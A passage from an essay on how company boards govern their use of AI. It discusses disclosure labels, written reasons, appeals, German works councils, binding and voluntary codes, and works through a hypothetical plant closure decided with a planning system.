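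Deloitte's *Board use of AI* reports that many respondents to its survey were unsure whether their boards used AI at all. In *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom*, an early 2026 survey by the Norwegian School of Economics, three in four board members used it in some form for board work. The survey went out through board networks and LinkedIn, so people enthusiastic about AI may have been more likely to answer. Still, a director who doesn't know that six colleagues asked the same chatbot about a deal may mistake their agreement for six separate opinions.

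A label is useful only if it is specific. The New Zealand guide has "AI assisted" on its cover and credits several pictures to Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, but a reader can't tell whether AI also helped with the advice. A board would learn much more from "The system forecast demand, and nobody has checked the forecast" than from "AI assisted".

Disclosure creates records, and records can make people less frank. AICD warns that opponents in a lawsuit may obtain AI transcripts of meetings, and quotes a lawyer who considers the effect on open discussion "arguably the biggest risk of all". The New Zealand guide recommends that boards delete recordings as soon as practicable. Routine deletion under a rule made in advance is very different from the way Krafton's chief executive deleted his chat logs, but it has to stop once a dispute is likely. A board could keep the disclosures and its final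 reasons, and delete the transcript.

### Reasons that stand without the system

Before an important decision takes effect, the person making it could write down reasons that do not cite the AI system. For a factory closure, "The presses need replacing within two years, and the cheapest quote is 14 million" would count, even if a model found the quote, but "The model scored closure at 83" would not. A director who has no reasons beyond the model's output has not made the decision. Written reasons also give the people affected something to dispute, since a machinist may know that the presses were overhauled last spring.

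Applied strictly, however, the test would rule out some good reasons, such as a system's record of accurate forecasts. It works better if people may cite the system for what will probably happen, but not for what the company should do about it. A director may cite the model's forecast that demand will fall by a fifth, but must then explain why this justifies closing the plant.

Written reasons are still weak evidence of thought unless someone, preferably a person who knows the plant, questions the writer face to face. No one seems to have tested the requirement to give written reasons on a board. It has indirect support from the flight experiments on automation bias, in which volunteers made fewer errors when they expected to answer for the quality of their decisions.

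### An appeal to someone who can say yes

Whoever hears an appeal should have the power and time to reverse the decision, and should have had no part in making it. Where possible, the appeal should be heard before the decision takes effect, since a worker who wins after eight months without pay has already lost a lot.

The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to give workers written reasons when they suspend or end an account, and to answer a request for review within two weeks. Companies outside the directive can mostly choose whether to offer such protections. Australia's AI Ethics Principles, which Bell reproduces, include a timely process for people to challenge the use or outcome of an AI system that significantly affects them, but the principles are voluntary.

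Appeals correct only the mistakes that people contest. At UnitedHealth, patients allegedly appealed against about one refusal in 500. A company can check for other mistakes by having a person re-examine a random sample of uncontested decisions. If 10% of those decisions were wrong, a sample of 50 would contain about five mistakes, with only about a 0.5% chance of containing none. The review takes a few days of someone's time. If it finds mistakes, the company then has to correct them, which is a bigger burden than the review itself.

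### Workers' part in choosing the system

Most of these arrangements begin to work only after a company has chosen its software. Workers often know things that the people buying it don't, such as how often the scanners lose their connection. Shaw reports that Nicholas Davis of the University of Technology Sydney urges boards to listen to how employees experience AI. Bell quotes an Australian investors' body that expects boards to have ways to understand the workforce's view of it. Neither proposal would oblige anyone to act on what workers said.

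German law gives employees more power. Those in all but the smallest workplaces may elect a works council to represent them. The employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and if the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. Since 2021 the council has also been able to bring in an expert at the employer's expense when it has to assess AI.

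These rights have limits. In 2024 a labour court in Hamburg refused to let a works council block optional use of ChatGPT, because employees used private accounts and the employer could not see the data. A council also can't veto the closure of a plant, though it can insist on negotiations and compensation. Employees can also influence decisions through the supervisory board in German companies with more than 2,000 staff, where their representatives hold half the seats. But the chair, who normally comes from the shareholders' side, can break a tie.

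Negotiation may take months, and a works council mainly represents the company's current employees, who might accept a system that moves the worst shifts to outside contractors. The evidence that negotiation improves the technology, such as the laboratory experiment on algorithmic management, is promising but limited.

### What the codes and laws require

Only two of the main instruments are binding by themselves, and neither deals with a director who asks a chatbot how to vote.

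| Instrument | Is it binding? | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| UK Senior Managers regime | Yes, for most financial firms | Approved managers with written responsibilities, who must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches |
| German works council law | Yes, where employees have elected a council | Agreement on technology that can monitor staff; negotiation over closures |
| G20/OECD Principles of Corporate Governance | No | Objective judgement by boards; freedom for countries to develop employee participation |
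| King V | No, though stock exchange rules can require companies to report on a code | Powers reserved to the board; accountability for delegated tasks; human override in proportion to risk |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No, unless a contract requires it; companies can obtain certification | A management system for AI, with assigned roles, risk assessments and audits |
| ISO/IEC 38507 | No | Oversight of the organisation's AI by its governing body, which stays accountable |
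| Australian directors' institute guidance | No | Human checks on AI output; directors' contributions before AI's |
| New Zealand directors' institute guidance | No | Labels on AI-assisted papers; disclosure by directors; human judgement as the final authority |

The two ISO/IEC documents are international technical standards. Companies cite ISO/IEC 42001 most, but according to Bell it does not directly address directors' use of AI in the boardroom. A company could therefore be certified for its management of AI while its directors paste board papers into a public chatbot.

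Voluntary guidance can still affect directors because it bears on their binding duties. Quigley, Goatley and Hickey (2026), in *Corporate Governance 2026*, explain that New Zealand law does not prescribe who must oversee AI, but that a director who relies on it uncritically may breach existing duties. Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026) describes a similar position in South Africa, with no express rule on board oversight of AI but an indirect duty under existing law and standards. A court deciding what a careful director would have done might well look at the guidance. AICD's *AI and board reporting* notes that the judge in *ASIC v Bekier* said AICD's report repaid "close reading", although AICD had presented it as a prompt for discussion rather than a statement of better practice. Such guidance matters more in Australia than in most countries because a public regulator can sue directors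 there, which ASIC's *It's tough being a director* describes as unusual.

King V took effect on 1 January 2026. The head of the institute that publishes it said in JSE Magazine's *Critical point* that it was too early to judge its impact.

### The plant closure, step by step

Suppose the ageing plant is in Germany, and a planning system recommends closing it. On the system's figures, closing would earn 2 million a year more than converting it but cost 350 more jobs. A company that used all these arrangements might proceed like this:

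1. The head of planning owns the system. She answers for its data and for whether it considered conversion properly. She does not answer for the value it puts on a job, because the management board set that.
2. The finance chief signs the board paper and answers for what it includes and omits. His label explains that the system made both profit forecasts and that his staff checked the building costs against two quotes but did not check the training costs. He puts the system's recommendation in a separate annex.
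3. The eight members of the management board read the paper without the annex and record their first views. Five would close the plant and three would convert it. One of the three mentions the company's promise to the town. Each answers for their own view.
4. The company consults the works council before deciding anything. The council's expert finds that the system assumed 18 months of retraining, although the plant's own trainers managed a similar change in seven. Correcting this adds 500,000 a year to the profit from converting. The head of planning answers for the mistake, and the finance chief for sending the paper to the board without checking the training costs.
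5. The board votes six to two to convert the plant. The gap is now 1.5 million a year, so the majority is giving up about 4,300 a year for each of the 350 jobs. Its written reasons are the promise and the difficulty of finding similar work nearby, and they don't cite the system. The board's members answer to the supervisory board, which may think they have been too generous with the shareholders' money.
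6. Fifty people still have to go, and personnel software proposes a list. German law requires the employer to consider length of service, age, dependants and severe disability. The personnel director signs the list and answers for it.
7. A machinist on the list appeals before the notices go out. She joined in 2001, but the payroll records begin in 2015, so the software credited her with 11 years of service instead of 25. The head of operations, who had no part in the list, has the power to take her off it and answers for the result of the appeal. The works council must also have a hearing before each dismissal, and anyone the company dismisses has three weeks to go to a labour court.

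If the machinist's complaint succeeds, the company may put somebody else on the list in her place. The same fault has probably affected everyone who joined before 2015. Panellists in Shaw's account pointed out that errors in automated systems are much more correlated than human errors, so the software's owner should recheck the whole list even though only one person complained.

### Paperwork in place of judgement

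This process gives the company a register, labels, first views, written reasons and an appeal file, all of which could become what Michael Power called "rituals of verification". In *The Audit Society* (1997), Power argued that as audits spread through British public life, auditors increasingly checked organisations' systems of control instead of the work itself. An organisation could then satisfy its auditors by keeping good records, even if its work was poor. Similarly, a board that completed every form but always followed the AI's advice might look better in court than one that debated at length but kept brief notes.

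Board papers have already grown partly because they protect the people who prepare them from criticism, as the judge in *Bekier* observed. King V at least guards against treating procedure as proof of good governance, since an organisation "cannot claim to have sound governance" merely by adopting the recommended practices. The organisation must also achieve good outcomes, but the board itself gives the opinion on whether it has.

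A company could get better evidence by testing whether people catch mistakes. Some airports insert images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real luggage and record how often screeners notice them. A company could likewise plant 40 wrong recommendations a year among those its reviewers see, and cancel any they approve before anyone is harmed. If the reviewers caught only 12, the company would learn that they had missed 70% of the planted errors, which its paperwork would not have shown. Directors could agree to work through a flawed past case once a year instead, because tricking them with false board papers would do more harm than good. The company could consider removing arrangements that never catch anything or change a decision, except for emergency powers such as the owner's right to stop the system, which it should hope to use rarely.

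### Owners as scapegoats

A named owner is also a convenient person to blame. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new IT system, and many could not use their accounts. Regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 one of them fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure the bank managed its IT supplier adequately. Named responsibility worked here in that an individual had to answer for a failure of technology. But a critic could reasonably ask whether such a regime leads regulators to the people who contributed most to a failure or to those who are easiest to identify.

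The British rule gives managers some protection, because a manager who took reasonable steps has not broken it. A company can add to this by recording what a system's owner asks for and who refuses. If the head of planning asked in March for two more people to check the system and the finance chief said no, the company should record the refusal under the finance chief's name. The owner should also be senior enough to change the target and the workload. A clerk who approves 400 payments a day can change neither, so naming the clerk as owner would make them a formal scapegoat.

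### Slower companies and faster rivals

All of this takes time, and a rival may skip it. Some of the people AICD interviewed worry about falling behind, including the head of the data company Quantium, who warns that directors risk losing relevance if they don't use AI themselves. He has an interest in directors using AI, but the worry has some basis. If closing really would earn an extra 2 million a year, delaying the closure for consultation costs about 115,000 over three weeks, or 1 million over six months.

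AI can save some of the time this process takes. One director in AICD's report used two AI models to plan for scenarios up to 2050, and finished in less than a day work that would have taken a specialist months. A company that saves months on analysis has time for a few weeks of argument. It also needs the full process only for the few decisions on its reserved list. It can let a system choose delivery routes, for example, without asking anyone for a first view.

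Working faster with AI can also lead to more errors. In a poll at the AI governance webinar Shaw describes, more than half of respondents reported higher productivity from AI, but around 30% reported more errors from relying on it too much. Respondents had chosen to attend the webinar, so the figures may not hold for other companies.

The best evidence that giving workers a say need not harm a company comes from Germany. *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, compares smaller stock corporations founded before and after a 1994 reform, which exempted only the new ones from having to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board. The economists found no sign that the seats reduced profitability, and the companies that had to provide them invested more in buildings and machinery. The study was not about AI, and workers held only a minority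 of the seats, but it counts against the view that workers on boards mainly slow companies down.

The objection is stronger where companies profit from carelessness. A company that skips appeals saves money on every wrongful dismissal it leaves uncorrected, while the dismissed workers bear the loss. Its rivals can't remove that advantage by being careful, and a voluntary code doesn't help them because the companies that most need it can ignore it. A binding rule, such as the Platform Work Directive's right to a human review, imposes the same cost on every platform in the market.
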